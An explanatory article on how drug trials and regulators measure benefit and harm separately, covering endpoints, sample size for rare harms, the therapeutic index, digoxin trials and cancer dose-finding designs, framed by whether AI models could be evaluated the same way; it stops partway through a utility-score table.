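# Separate measures of benefit and harm in drug evaluation, and whether AI could be scored the same way

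## How drug trials count benefit and harm

Drug evaluation is the study of what a medicine does to people, before and after it goes on sale. Companies run most of the trials, and a public regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judges the results. A medicine can relieve a disease and injure the patient at the same dose, so trials count benefit and harm separately. Regulators later decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a stated use, a judgement they call benefit-risk assessment. Similarly, an AI model that helps most of its users may give a few of them dangerous advice, and its developer has to decide whether to report benefit and harm as one score or two.

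An endpoint is an outcome that a trial defines in advance and counts in every group. Efficacy endpoints measure benefit, such as fewer strokes or longer survival, and safety endpoints measure harm, such as major bleeding. Trials record most harm more loosely, as adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it, so a leg broken while skiing counts. If someone judges that the drug caused the event, it counts as an adverse reaction.

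### Phases, chance and blinding

Drug trials in people run in four phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take small and then rising doses while researchers check what doses the body tolerates. In phase 2, perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease take the drug while researchers look for signs of an effect and a workable dose. Phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands of patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Phase 4 studies take place after approval.

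*E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 1998) is the standard reference on the statistics of drug trials. It is the American edition of a guideline from ICH, through which regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common rules. It divides trials by purpose into exploratory trials, which researchers may change as results come in, and confirmatory trials, mostly in phase 3, which test a hypothesis the researchers wrote down beforehand.

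In a randomized trial, patients are assigned at random to get the drug or not. This tends to make the groups alike in everything that affects the outcome, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them suggests an effect of the drug. Blinding protects the comparison after patients are assigned. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is taking the drug, so the placebo has to look and taste like it. But side effects can reveal who is taking the drug. A patient with a dry mouth may guess correctly, and so may the doctor who rates the patient's improvement. These guesses can bias the ratings, so harm can distort the measurement of benefit even in a trial that counts the two separately.

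Each confirmatory trial should generally have a single primary endpoint, and FDA expects it to be an efficacy endpoint in most cases. The endpoint has to be defined exactly. "Mortality" is too vague, because researchers could compare either the share of patients alive on a fixed date or the whole pattern of survival times, and the results may differ. Changing the primary endpoint after seeing which patients received which treatment is almost always unacceptable.

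Trials often report results as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which an event occurs in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In an invented trial with 2,000 people in each group, 200 people on placebo (10%) and 150 on the drug (7.5%) have a heart attack over two years. The hazard ratio is about 0.74, so at any given moment a person on the drug has roughly a quarter less risk. Another trial of the same drug would give a somewhat different figure, so the ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 trials out of 100. Here it runs from about 0.60 to 0.91. Since the whole range is below 1, chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

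### Who belongs in each analysis

Some people in any trial stop taking their tablets, and some never start. When measuring efficacy, analysts usually still count these people in the group they were randomly assigned to, which is called the intention-to-treat principle. People who stop tend to differ from those who continue (they may be sicker, for example), so an analysis that excluded them would no longer compare the randomized groups. Including people who don't take the drug also dilutes the measured effect, which is the safer direction for an error in a trial meant to show that a drug works. A later addendum to E9 (ICH, 2020) ties the principle to the effect of a treatment policy, meaning the effect of assigning people to a drug whether or not they keep taking it.

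Counting people who never took a drug makes its side effects look less common than they are. Suppose that 1,000 people are prescribed a drug, 200 never take it, and it causes nausea in a tenth of the rest. The 80 cases are 10% of those who took the drug but only 8% of everyone assigned to it, which is the intention-to-treat figure. Safety analyses therefore usually cover everyone who took at least one dose. FDA describes the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. Sloppy conduct makes real differences harder to detect and pushes the result towards the one the sponsor wants. Most safety comparisons have that form too, since the sponsor hopes to find no unacceptable difference. The benefit and harm percentages in one trial report may thus be based on different sets of people.

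### Two proofs in US law

American law did not always require evidence about both benefit and harm. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that was meant to appeal to children. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and no law required the company to test it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* reports that 105 patients died. A bill to replace the old drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, attributes its passage to the public outcry. From 1938 a manufacturer had to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it.

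The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 allowed FDA to judge new drugs only on safety, so companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked. The US Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in Weinberger v. Hynson (reproduced by FindLaw) gives an example. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning applied to sell Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify those claims, but still let the drug onto the market.

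That changed in 1962, again after a disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that FDA had never approved, had caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns outside the United States. FDA's *Part III* recounts that the amendments that followed required companies to show efficacy as well as safety and ordered the agency to review every drug introduced since 1938. Although the thalidomide scandal was about harm, the biggest new requirement was proof of benefit. Much of the amendments' substance had come from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, and the scandal won them the votes to pass.

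The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so doctors' impressions were no longer enough. Expert panels then examined about 16,500 claims for the roughly 4,000 drugs still on sale under the old rules. According to the Supreme Court, 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs proved effective for everything their makers claimed. Twenty-four years of safety review had evidently not shown whether drugs worked. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has separate grounds for refusing a drug when there is too little information to tell whether it is safe and when there is too little evidence that it has the effect claimed on its label.

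### One named benefit, hundreds of possible harms

The law puts the two proofs side by side, but they are very unequal tasks for a statistician. A sponsor chooses the benefit in advance and recruits enough people to detect it. By the conventions that FDA describes, the trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding an effect that is not there and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is. Missing it 20% of the time is the same as having 80% power. For two groups with event rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula gives the number of people needed in each:

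n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. For a fall in heart attacks from 10% to 7.5%, the term in brackets is 0.159 and the squared difference is 0.000625. This makes n about 2,000, so the invented trial above was just large enough.

Now suppose the same drug doubles the risk of liver failure, from 1 to 2 per 1,000. This is a far bigger relative effect than a fall of a quarter, but the bracket is now 0.003 and the squared difference is one millionth, so n is about 23,500 per group, nearly twelve times as many people. The trial with 2,000 people per group would show, on average, two cases on placebo and four on the drug. That gives a hazard ratio of 2 with a confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 11, which is compatible both with a drug that prevents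 more than half of all liver failure and with one that increases the risk tenfold.

This also assumes that somebody thought of liver failure beforehand. Some harms are predictable from related drugs or animal studies, but the FDA points out that the range of possible adverse effects is very large and that unforeseen ones are always possible. If analysts instead look at everything, comparing 200 kinds of event at the 5% level, a harmless drug will differ "significantly" from placebo on about ten of them by chance, provided all are common enough to test properly. They could require stronger evidence for each comparison by dividing the 5% by 200, but detecting the doubling of liver failure would then take about 61,000 people per group.

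FDA's guideline tolerates false alarms in safety data because a missed harm is usually the greater worry. Analysts therefore mostly describe what happened in each group, with confidence intervals where these help, and use significance tests mainly to flag results for a closer look. For the same reason, stopping a trial early for success normally requires more evidence than stopping it for harm. A sponsor can also make a harm the primary endpoint and size the trial to detect it, but such trials may need far more people and only work for a harm that someone already suspects.

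### What it means to see no cases

Often the safety record of a new drug contains no cases at all of the harm in question. How reassuring that is depends on how many people took the drug. If the true rate is p, the chance that one person escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

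For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of n people has the event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The ICH guideline E1, which the European Medicines Agency issued as *Population Exposure* (1995), sets out how many people should take a drug before approval if it is for long-term use in a condition that is not life-threatening. The rule of three converts these numbers into upper limits on the rate of any harm that did not occur in the people who took the drug.

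| People exposed under ICH E1 | Length of treatment | Highest plausible rate if no one has the event |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 |

The guideline itself gives the 3% figure for the one-year group. It also states that development before approval is not expected to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000. If a drug harms 1 in 1,000 people, there is a 22% chance that no cases will appear among 1,500 people. If a million patients then take the drug, it will harm about 1,000 of them.

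Finding no cases of an adverse event in a trial is informative only if the event rarely happens without the drug. Some patients in a large trial will have heart attacks whatever they take, and researchers need a control group to know how many to expect. The European Medicines Agency notes that data on longer exposure often come from studies without a concurrent control group. These data also tend to cover the fewest patients, so the evidence tends to be weakest for harms that develop slowly.

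E1 allows exceptions, and in some of them a judgement about the drug's benefit helps decide how much safety data a sponsor must collect. A sponsor may need a larger safety database when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when only a fraction of the people who take the drug will benefit, as with preventive treatment of healthy people.

For decades the FDA generally wanted two trials that showed a drug's benefit. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced on the agency's behalf that the default would become one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism. They calculate that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025), but they think modern biology can provide that protection in other ways. Their calculation concerns false claims of benefit.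 A second trial of equal size also doubles the number of people in whom a harm can appear. If a harm occurs in none of 3,000 people, researchers can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, whereas with 1,500 people they can rule out only a rate above 1 in 500. When nobody has predicted the harm, knowing the drug's mechanism is no substitute for testing it in more people.

Prasad and Makary reply to critics that FDA also approved drugs with serious safety problems under the two-trial rule, and they pair the change with a plan to collect more data after approval. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the June 2026 draft guidance allows for further trials where safety or the benefit-risk balance requires them, though the law firm expects FDA to treat those cases as exceptions. The shift began before the announcement.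 Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that new approvals since 2017 have most often relied on one study.

### One score or two

Because harm is much harder to measure than benefit, some trials have asked the treating doctor for a single rating of the drug's benefits and harms together, called global usefulness. FDA advises against using this rating as a primary endpoint. Two drugs can earn the same rating with very different mixtures of good and bad effects, and a drug that does almost nothing can, by having fewer side effects, match or beat one that works. If a sponsor insists on such a rating, FDA wants separate efficacy and safety outcomes as primary endpoints alongside it.

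Counting benefit and harm separately also has a weakness, because separate totals of strokes prevented and bleeds caused cannot show whether the patients who bled were the ones the drug saved from a stroke. Each patient takes the benefit and the harm together, so someone still has to combine the two, with or without a formula. When can researchers measure benefit and harm separately, and what do they lose by combining them?

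## Digoxin and the ratio of toxic to effective dose

The oldest way to combine a drug's benefit and harm in one number is to divide its toxic dose by its effective dose. Pharmacologists call the result the therapeutic index. It only makes sense for something taken in doses, which is an obstacle to calculating a similar figure for an AI model. Digoxin, a heart drug from foxglove, has one of the smallest indexes of any commonly used medicine. Reference works put it at about 2, meaning that the typical toxic dose is only twice the typical effective dose.

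*Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) traces digoxin's scientific use to William Withering, an English physician who in 1785 described foxglove as a treatment for dropsy, the swelling that comes with heart failure. Digoxin partly blocks the pump that moves sodium out of heart muscle cells. As sodium builds up, the cells clear less calcium, and the extra calcium makes the muscle contract harder. The drug also slows the heart by increasing the activity of the vagus nerve. With too much digoxin, the calcium can trigger dangerous rhythms and the heart can slow too much. Benefit and harm come from the same actions, and the difference between them depends largely on how much of the drug is in the body.

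### Why medians replaced minimum doses

Paul Ehrlich, the German physician who introduced the syphilis drug Salvarsan in 1910, compared the smallest dose that cured an infected animal with the largest dose the animal could tolerate. A drug was better if the curative dose was a smaller fraction of the tolerated dose. Today's index inverts this ratio, so a higher value is better. Cancer trials use a later version of Ehrlich's tolerated dose, called the maximum tolerated dose.

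Both of Ehrlich's doses were extremes, and extremes depend on how many animals a researcher tests. Suppose that a poison's median lethal dose is 100 mg and that individual lethal doses are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1 log10 units, about two-thirds of animals have a lethal dose between 79 and 126 mg. In a group of 10 animals, the most sensitive one will typically die at about 70 mg. In a group of 1,000, it will typically die at about 47 mg, so the "minimal lethal dose" falls by a third although the poison is the same.

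Deranged Physiology's *Therapeutic index, ED50, TD50 and LD50*, a guide for trainee intensive-care doctors, quotes the remedy that the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed in 1927. He suggested replacing the minimal lethal dose with the dose that kills half of a large group, abbreviated LD50. Trevan's own curve came from 370 mice given cocaine. Using more animals makes the estimate of this median dose more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The median is also the easiest point to locate, because a small change in dose there changes whether many animals live or die. Estimating the dose that kills 1% with the same precision would take about nine times as many animals near that dose.

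A median still gives no information about the rest of the curve. Pillai, Katsumi and colleagues (2021) argue in *John William Trevan's concept of Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)* that the whole relation between dose and deaths, which Trevan called the "characteristic", is more specific to a substance than its LD50. They doubt that ranking chemicals by LD50 alone means much.

### Two drugs with an index of 10

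For drugs, the effective counterpart of the LD50 is the ED50, the dose at which half of a population shows the desired effect. The TD50 is the dose at which half shows a stated toxic effect. The usual definition of the therapeutic index is

therapeutic index = TD50 ÷ ED50

Some versions of the ratio use the LD50 as the numerator instead, which limits them to animal data. A stricter ratio, called the margin of safety or certain safety factor, is TD1 ÷ ED99, the dose that poisons 1% of people divided by the dose that works for 99%. If it is above 1, some dose works for at least 99% of people and poisons at most 1%.

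Take two invented drugs, each with an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg. People's sensitivity is log-normal for both, but it varies much more for drug B. The 1st and 99th percentiles of a bell curve lie 2.33 standard deviations from the middle, so for a standard deviation of σ log10 units,

TD1 ÷ ED99 = (TD50 ÷ ED50) × 10^(−4.65σ)

| | Drug A (σ = 0.1) | Drug B (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| TD50 ÷ ED50 | 10 | 10 |
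| ED99 | 17 mg | 50 mg |
| TD1 | 59 mg | 20 mg |
| TD1 ÷ ED99 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

At 20 mg, drug A works for nearly everyone and poisons almost no one. The same dose of drug B poisons 1% of people and works for only 84%. Raising the dose to 50 mg to treat the others will poison 16%. With this much variation, a drug needs an index of 25 just to have a margin of safety of 1. A drug's toxic and effective curves can also differ in steepness. Deranged Physiology draws two drugs with the same index, one of which kills about 10% of people at its ED50 while the other kills no one at that dose.

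The margin of safety has its own problems. It doesn't require finding a dose that is toxic to half of the subjects, but it depends on the two ends of the curves, where data are scarcest. Many drugs have no ED99 because no dose works for 99% of patients. And if the toxic effect is mild, few doctors would reject a dose because 1% of patients experience it.

Doctors more often use the term therapeutic window, the range of doses or blood levels that is effective without unacceptable toxicity. Drug B has a window for a doctor who will accept 80% benefit, but not for one who insists on 99% benefit and at most 1% harm. The window's width therefore depends partly on a judgement about what is acceptable, which the index leaves out.

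### What the ratio omits

A drug has a separate therapeutic index for each pair of effects compared. Published indexes for remifentanil, an opioid used in anaesthesia, are as high as 33,000, but anaesthetists still have to watch the patient's breathing because ordinary doses suppress it. The choice of benefit matters just as much. An antibiotic's ED50 (median effective dose) could be the dose that stops bacteria from growing or the dose that cures the infection. The ED50 may also be far from the dose that patients take. According to a paper cited by Deranged Physiology, doctors sometimes prescribe the blood-pressure drug candesartan at 32 times its ED50.

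The ratio also doesn't account for how severe the toxic effect is. A drug that causes nausea at three times its effective dose has the same ratio as one that stops the heart at three times its effective dose.

Some harms have no meaningful TD50. A tiny dose can cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in a susceptible person, while other people don't have the reaction at any dose. Other harms take too long to appear in a trial, so a 12-month trial of cigarettes would not have found that they cause cancer. Even when a harm depends on dose, it can also depend on how fast the drug is given. A dose of the epilepsy drug phenytoin that is harmless as a slow infusion may kill as a rapid injection.

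### Measuring the blood instead of the dose

Since the two curves describe populations, they don't show how the effective and toxic doses are related within one person. Suppose people differ in their response to drug B only because some clear it from the blood faster than others. Someone who needs 50 mg can then tolerate up to 500 mg, and someone poisoned by 20 mg needs only 2 mg. Everyone has a tenfold margin, but at different doses. A doctor who measures the level in each patient's blood and adjusts the dose can keep the patient within that margin. If people differ instead in how their tissues react to a given level, the blood test won't help.

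Patients on digoxin differ both in the blood level a dose produces and in how sensitive they are to that level. The kidneys remove about 70% of the drug, so levels can rise sharply in a patient whose kidneys are failing, and several common medicines also raise them. According to Saad and colleagues, doctors usually first check the level about 7 to 10 days after treatment starts. They wait at least 6 to 8 hours after a dose, because until then the drug is still moving from the blood into the tissues and the reading is misleading. But low potassium or magnesium makes the heart more sensitive to the same level, and doctors have reported poisoning at levels inside the recommended range. It is also hard to keep seriously ill patients within that range. In *Surveillance of Digoxin Concentrations in Critically Ill Individuals with Heart Failure*, 73 of 103 intensive-care patients had readings both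 below and above it during their stay.

Regulators have special rules for drugs like digoxin. The US Code of Federal Regulations describes a narrow therapeutic ratio as a less than twofold difference between the median lethal and median effective doses, or between the lowest toxic and lowest effective blood levels. Safe use must also require careful dose adjustment and monitoring. FDA's later working definition has no numerical cut-off. It covers drugs for which a small difference in dose or blood level may lead to serious treatment failure, or to adverse reactions that threaten life or cause lasting disability. The agency also considers whether doctors adjust the dose in small steps, often under 20%, and whether blood levels stay fairly steady within each patient. If levels swung widely, they would repeatedly leave the narrow range that is both safe and effective, and the drug would be very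 hard to use.

These rules matter most for generic copies. For an ordinary drug, the 90% confidence interval for the copy's average blood exposure normally has to lie between 80% and 125% of the original's. The European Medicines Agency narrows this range to about 90–111% for narrow-index drugs. The FDA sets tighter limits the less the original drug's levels vary within a person.

### The DIG trial

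None of these ratios measures whether patients do better on the drug. The Digitalis Investigation Group (1997) tested this in *The effect of digoxin on mortality and morbidity in patients with heart failure*. In its main trial, known as DIG, it randomly assigned 6,800 patients to digoxin or placebo. All had an ejection fraction of 45% or less, meaning the heart's main chamber pumped out at most 45% of its blood with each beat. The patients also took the standard drugs of the time and were followed for an average of 37 months.

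About the same share of patients died on digoxin (34.8%) as on placebo (35.1%), a risk ratio of 0.99 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.07. But 26.8% of digoxin patients were hospitalized for worsening heart failure, compared with 34.7% on placebo, or one fewer patient for every 13 treated. Deaths from worsening heart failure also seemed to fall (risk ratio 0.88, interval 0.77 to 1.01). If that fall was real, deaths from other causes must have risen by about as much, since the totals hardly differed. Total deaths can stay the same because a drug neither prevents nor causes deaths, or because it prevents about as many as it causes.

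The trial failed because its primary endpoint was death, which digoxin did not reduce. *Cardiac glycosides*, a review of the drug class that includes digoxin, notes that a combined endpoint of cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure would have shown a reduction of about 15%. American guidelines gave digoxin their strongest recommendation in 2005, then downgraded it in 2009 and again in 2022. The committee that first downgraded it wrote that a new drug with such a narrow balance of risk and benefit, and no effect on survival, would not have received the strongest recommendation.

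### Deaths by blood level

Patients in DIG had taken doses that doctors would now consider high, typically 0.25 mg a day, and researchers later asked whether the average result combined a benefit at low blood levels with harm at high ones. Rathore and colleagues (2003) reanalysed the data in *Association of serum digoxin concentration and outcomes in patients with heart failure*, restricting their main analysis to men. Mortality was 6.3 percentage points lower than on placebo in men with 0.5–0.8 nanograms of digoxin per millilitre of blood (ng/mL), and 11.8 points higher in men with 1.2 ng/mL or more. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Lower Serum Digoxin Levels May Improve Mortality*, the analysis had too few women to show whether the pattern held for them.

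*Digoxin and reduction in mortality and hospitalization in heart failure* (Ahmed et al., 2006) included both sexes and added patients with stronger hearts from a smaller companion trial. At digoxin levels of 0.5–0.9 ng/mL, the hazard ratio for death was 0.77 after adjustment for other differences between patients. At 1.0 ng/mL and above, digoxin neither increased nor reduced deaths. The two analyses agree about low levels, but the evidence of harm at high levels depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Doctors nevertheless lowered their target from as much as 2.0 ng/mL to 0.5–0.9 ng/mL.

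DIG randomized patients to digoxin or placebo, not to a blood level. Two people can take the same dose and have levels of 0.7 and 1.5 ng/mL because the second has failing kidneys, which shorten life with or without digoxin. The low-level group therefore has a higher proportion of people with healthy kidneys than the placebo group. Even if digoxin did nothing, the low-level group could do better than the placebo group and the high-level group worse. The intensive-care study has the same problem on a small scale. Patients who died had higher digoxin levels than survivors, but they were also more likely to have liver failure, which was itself associated with higher levels.

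Ahmed and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. They had blood levels for only 1,687 patients, fewer than half of those who received digoxin. Gona and colleagues (2023), in *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity*, quote a meta-analysis of 52 studies that indicates how much bias can remain after adjustment. The risk ratio for death in people who took digoxin, compared with people who did not, was 1.76 in raw comparisons, 1.61 after adjustment, 1.18 in studies that matched similar patients and 0.99 in randomized trials. Doctors had tended to give digoxin to sicker patients, so most or all of the apparent harm came from the choice of patients.

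Rathore and colleagues suggested that at low levels digoxin mainly calms the hormonal and nervous responses that worsen heart failure, while at high levels its stimulation of the heart muscle does damage. This plausible mechanism makes their result more believable, but it doesn't remove the bias.

### New trials at lower doses

Three recent trials have compared drugs of this class with placebo, two of them with a low target level.

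| Trial | Drug and number randomized | Main outcome | Ratio for main outcome (95% interval) | Ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT-HF (2025) | Digitoxin, 1,240 | Death or first admission for heart failure | 0.82 (0.69–0.98) | 0.86 (0.69–1.07) |
| DECISION (2026) | Low-dose digoxin, 1,001 | Cardiovascular deaths plus all episodes of worsening heart failure | 0.81 (0.61–1.07) | 0.93 (0.69–1.26), cardiovascular only |
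| Dig-RHD (2026) | Digoxin, 1,769 | Death or new or worsening heart failure | 0.82 (0.70–0.97) | 0.94 (0.70–1.26) |

*Digitoxin in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction* (Bavendiek and colleagues, 2025) reports DIGIT-HF, a trial of a close relative of digoxin. The liver breaks digitoxin down, so its blood level depends much less on the kidneys than digoxin's does. Doctors checked the level once, after six weeks, and 34% of patients then needed a lower dose, according to *Interpreting the DIGIT-HF trial* (Leiva-Murillo, Ventosa-Blázquez and Solé-González, 2026). The main outcome occurred in 39.5% of patients on digitoxin and 44.1% on placebo, a clear but modest benefit.

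The evidence on harm is much weaker. Serious adverse events occurred in 29 digitoxin patients and 17 placebo patients, a ratio of 1.7 with an interval from about 0.9 to 3.0. The results are therefore consistent with digitoxin tripling these events or having no effect on them. The trial also enrolled little more than half of the planned 2,190 patients.

DECISION aimed for digoxin levels of 0.5–0.9 ng/mL, the range favoured by reanalyses of DIG. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported 238 main-outcome events on digoxin and 291 on placebo. The estimated effect is almost the same as in DIGIT-HF, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the trial missed its primary endpoint. Its patients had milder disease, and by the end more than a fifth of those remaining in each group had stopped their tablets. When the investigators analysed patients by the treatment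 they were actually taking, the digoxin-to-placebo ratio fell to 0.66 and became statistically significant. However, that analysis departs from the intention-to-treat principle and so loses the protection of randomization.

A follow-up to DECISION is harder to interpret. After the main trial, van der Meer, van Veldhuisen and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded withdrawal of randomized treatment with low-dose digoxin or placebo*, took 587 patients off their tablets without revealing who had been on the drug. Over six weeks there were 14 deaths or episodes of worsening heart failure among former digoxin patients and 2 in the placebo group. The investigators took this as support for a real benefit at a median level of only 0.6 ng/mL. But if stopping had only removed a benefit, the event rate should have risen to roughly that of the placebo group, about 6 per 100 patient-years, and instead it rose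 to 43. With so few events that figure is very uncertain, but it looks more like a rebound, in which stopping the drug itself causes harm. A rebound could also have affected the results of DIG, where more than 3,000 patients were already taking digoxin when they enrolled. Those assigned to placebo had to stop taking it, which may have made digoxin look better by comparison.

Dig-RHD tested digoxin in India in patients with rheumatic heart disease, in which an immune reaction to a throat infection damages the heart valves. Digoxin helped these patients too, but the trial excluded people with poor kidney function, whom it is most likely to poison.

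*Efficacy and Safety of Digitalis Glycosides in Heart Failure* (Damman, van Veldhuisen and Bauersachs, 2026) pooled three trials, DIG, DIGIT-HF and DECISION. Among the 9,013 patients, 26% of those on the drugs had an episode of worsening heart failure, against 33% of those on placebo. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.04. UMCG, the Dutch university hospital that led DECISION, nevertheless stated in a press release that patients on low-dose digoxin "die less frequently". Three-quarters of the pooled patients came from DIG, which used higher doses, so the analysis cannot rule out a small survival benefit at low doses, but it doesn't show one.

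None of these trials randomly assigned patients to a low or a high blood level of digoxin. They support the idea that low doses keep some people out of hospital, but the evidence for the upper limit of the drug's therapeutic window still comes mainly from comparing patients who differed in more than their blood levels.

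## Sotorasib and the choice of a cancer drug's dose

In 2021, FDA let Amgen sell the lung cancer drug sotorasib at 960 mg a day on condition that the company run a randomized trial comparing that dose with a lower one. Digoxin still lacks such a trial. Amgen randomly assigned 209 patients to 960 mg or 240 mg, and experts still disagree about which dose is better.

### Why cancer trials looked for the highest tolerable dose

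Traditional chemotherapy kills dividing cells in both tumours and healthy tissue such as bone marrow, so a higher dose generally does more good and more harm. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that researchers sought the highest dose patients could tolerate because benefit rose steeply with dose, the drugs were not very selective for cancer cells, and patients with a deadly disease and no good alternative would accept severe side effects.

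Before such a trial starts, researchers define its dose-limiting toxicities, the side effects severe enough to stop them from raising the dose. They usually count only those that appear in the first three or four weeks. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose at which the rate of these toxicities stays within a set limit, often around 30%. Researchers can find it in a few dozen patients without measuring benefit, because they assume the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective.

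Many newer drugs instead block a single protein that the tumour depends on. Once a drug has blocked nearly all of that protein, a higher dose can add little benefit. For a drug that binds reversibly, the blocked share is C ÷ (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that blocks half of the protein. A concentration of 9K blocks 90% of the protein, and four times that concentration blocks 97%. Suppose the drug also binds to a protein in healthy tissue, but more weakly, with a K 36 times as high. The same fourfold increase raises the blocked share of the healthy protein from 20% to 50%, so toxicity keeps rising after the benefit has levelled off.

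According to *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), modern drugs usually reach their maximum response before their maximum toxicity as the dose rises. Patients also take them for months or years, and FDA notes that even mild diarrhoea, if it persists, can affect whether people stay on a drug that long. A trial that counts only severe side effects in the first month will miss this, and a dose that makes people stop taking the drug can help them less.

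### The 3+3 design

The traditional way to find the MTD is the 3+3 design, whose rules need no statistician:

1. Three patients take the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, three new patients take the next dose up.
3. If one of them has one, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if all three of these escape.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, the trial stops raising the dose, and the dose below becomes the MTD.

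Let p be the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at some dose. The trial can move past that dose in two ways. Either the first three patients all escape, or exactly one of them is affected and the next three all escape:

chance of moving up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

If p is 30%, this is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49%. If p is 50%, it is 0.125 + 0.375 × 0.125, or about 17%. So a trial that reaches a dose that severely harms half the people who take it has about a one in six chance of going on to a higher dose.

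Choosing too low a dose is a more common error. Suppose five doses have true toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and researchers want the fourth. The trial has to get past each of the first four doses, and it may stop at any of them because a few patients happen to have toxic reactions. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 26% chance that the trial picks the fourth dose, a 69% chance that it picks a lower dose or none, and a 5% chance that it picks a higher one.

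### Continual reassessment and BOIN

The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, uses the results at every dose to estimate how toxicity changes with dose, whereas a 3+3 trial uses only the results at the current dose. Researchers first guess the toxicity rate at each dose, then assume the true rates equal these guesses raised to some power a. If a is 1, the guesses are right, and if it is below 1, the drug is more toxic than expected. After each group of patients, a computer re-estimates a, and the next patients take the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.

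Suppose the guesses are the five rates above, the target is 30%, and two of six patients have a dose-limiting toxicity at the third dose. The guess for that dose was 20%, but the observed rate is 33%. Solving 0.20ᵃ = 0.33 gives a = 0.68, and the five estimates become 13%, 21%, 33%, 44% and 62%. A real trial would also give some weight to the original guesses, which would move the estimates part of the way back toward them. The third dose is now closest to the target, so the next patients take it, whereas a 3+3 trial would have ruled it out. However, doctors have to trust a model they can't check by hand, and its curve may have the wrong shape.

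BOIN, the Bayesian optimal interval design, is simpler to run because researchers can print its rules before the trial starts. They choose a target rate, here 30%, along with a rate that would mean the dose is too low and one that would mean it is too high. By default these are 60% and 140% of the target, or 18% and 42%. The design then has two boundaries. The lower one is the observed rate that fits a true rate of 18% exactly as well as one of 30%, and the upper one fits 30% and 42% equally well. For any two rates a and b, with a the smaller, that point is

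boundary = ln[(1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ ln[b(1 − a) ÷ (a(1 − b))]

This gives boundaries of 23.6% and 35.9%. If the observed rate at the current dose is at or below the first boundary, the next patients take a higher dose. If it is at or above the second, they take a lower dose, and in between they take the same one. With six patients at a dose, the next dose is higher after one toxicity, the same after two and lower after three. Researchers also permanently drop a dose once the data make it very likely that its true rate is above the target. At the end, they choose the dose whose estimated rate is nearest to 30%.

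In simulations, both methods usually find the MTD more often than 3+3 does. But a more accurate search for the MTD is little use if a lower dose works just as well. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) consider it well established that conventional phase 1 designs cannot reliably identify doses that are both safe and effective, including in trials of traditional chemotherapy.

### Scoring response and toxicity together

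For a drug whose benefit levels off, researchers need the optimal biological dose (OBD), which has the best balance of benefit and toxicity and is often below the MTD. In some trial designs, researchers look for the OBD by giving each combination of benefit and toxicity a score, called a utility. In this invented example, doctors score the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, and agree on scores for the two outcomes in between.

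| Outcome | Score | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour responds, no severe toxicity | 100 | 19% | 36% | 35% |
| Tumour responds, severe toxicity | 60 | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| No response, no severe toxicity | 40 | 76% | 54% | 35% |
| No response, severe toxicity | 0 | 4% | 6% | 15% |
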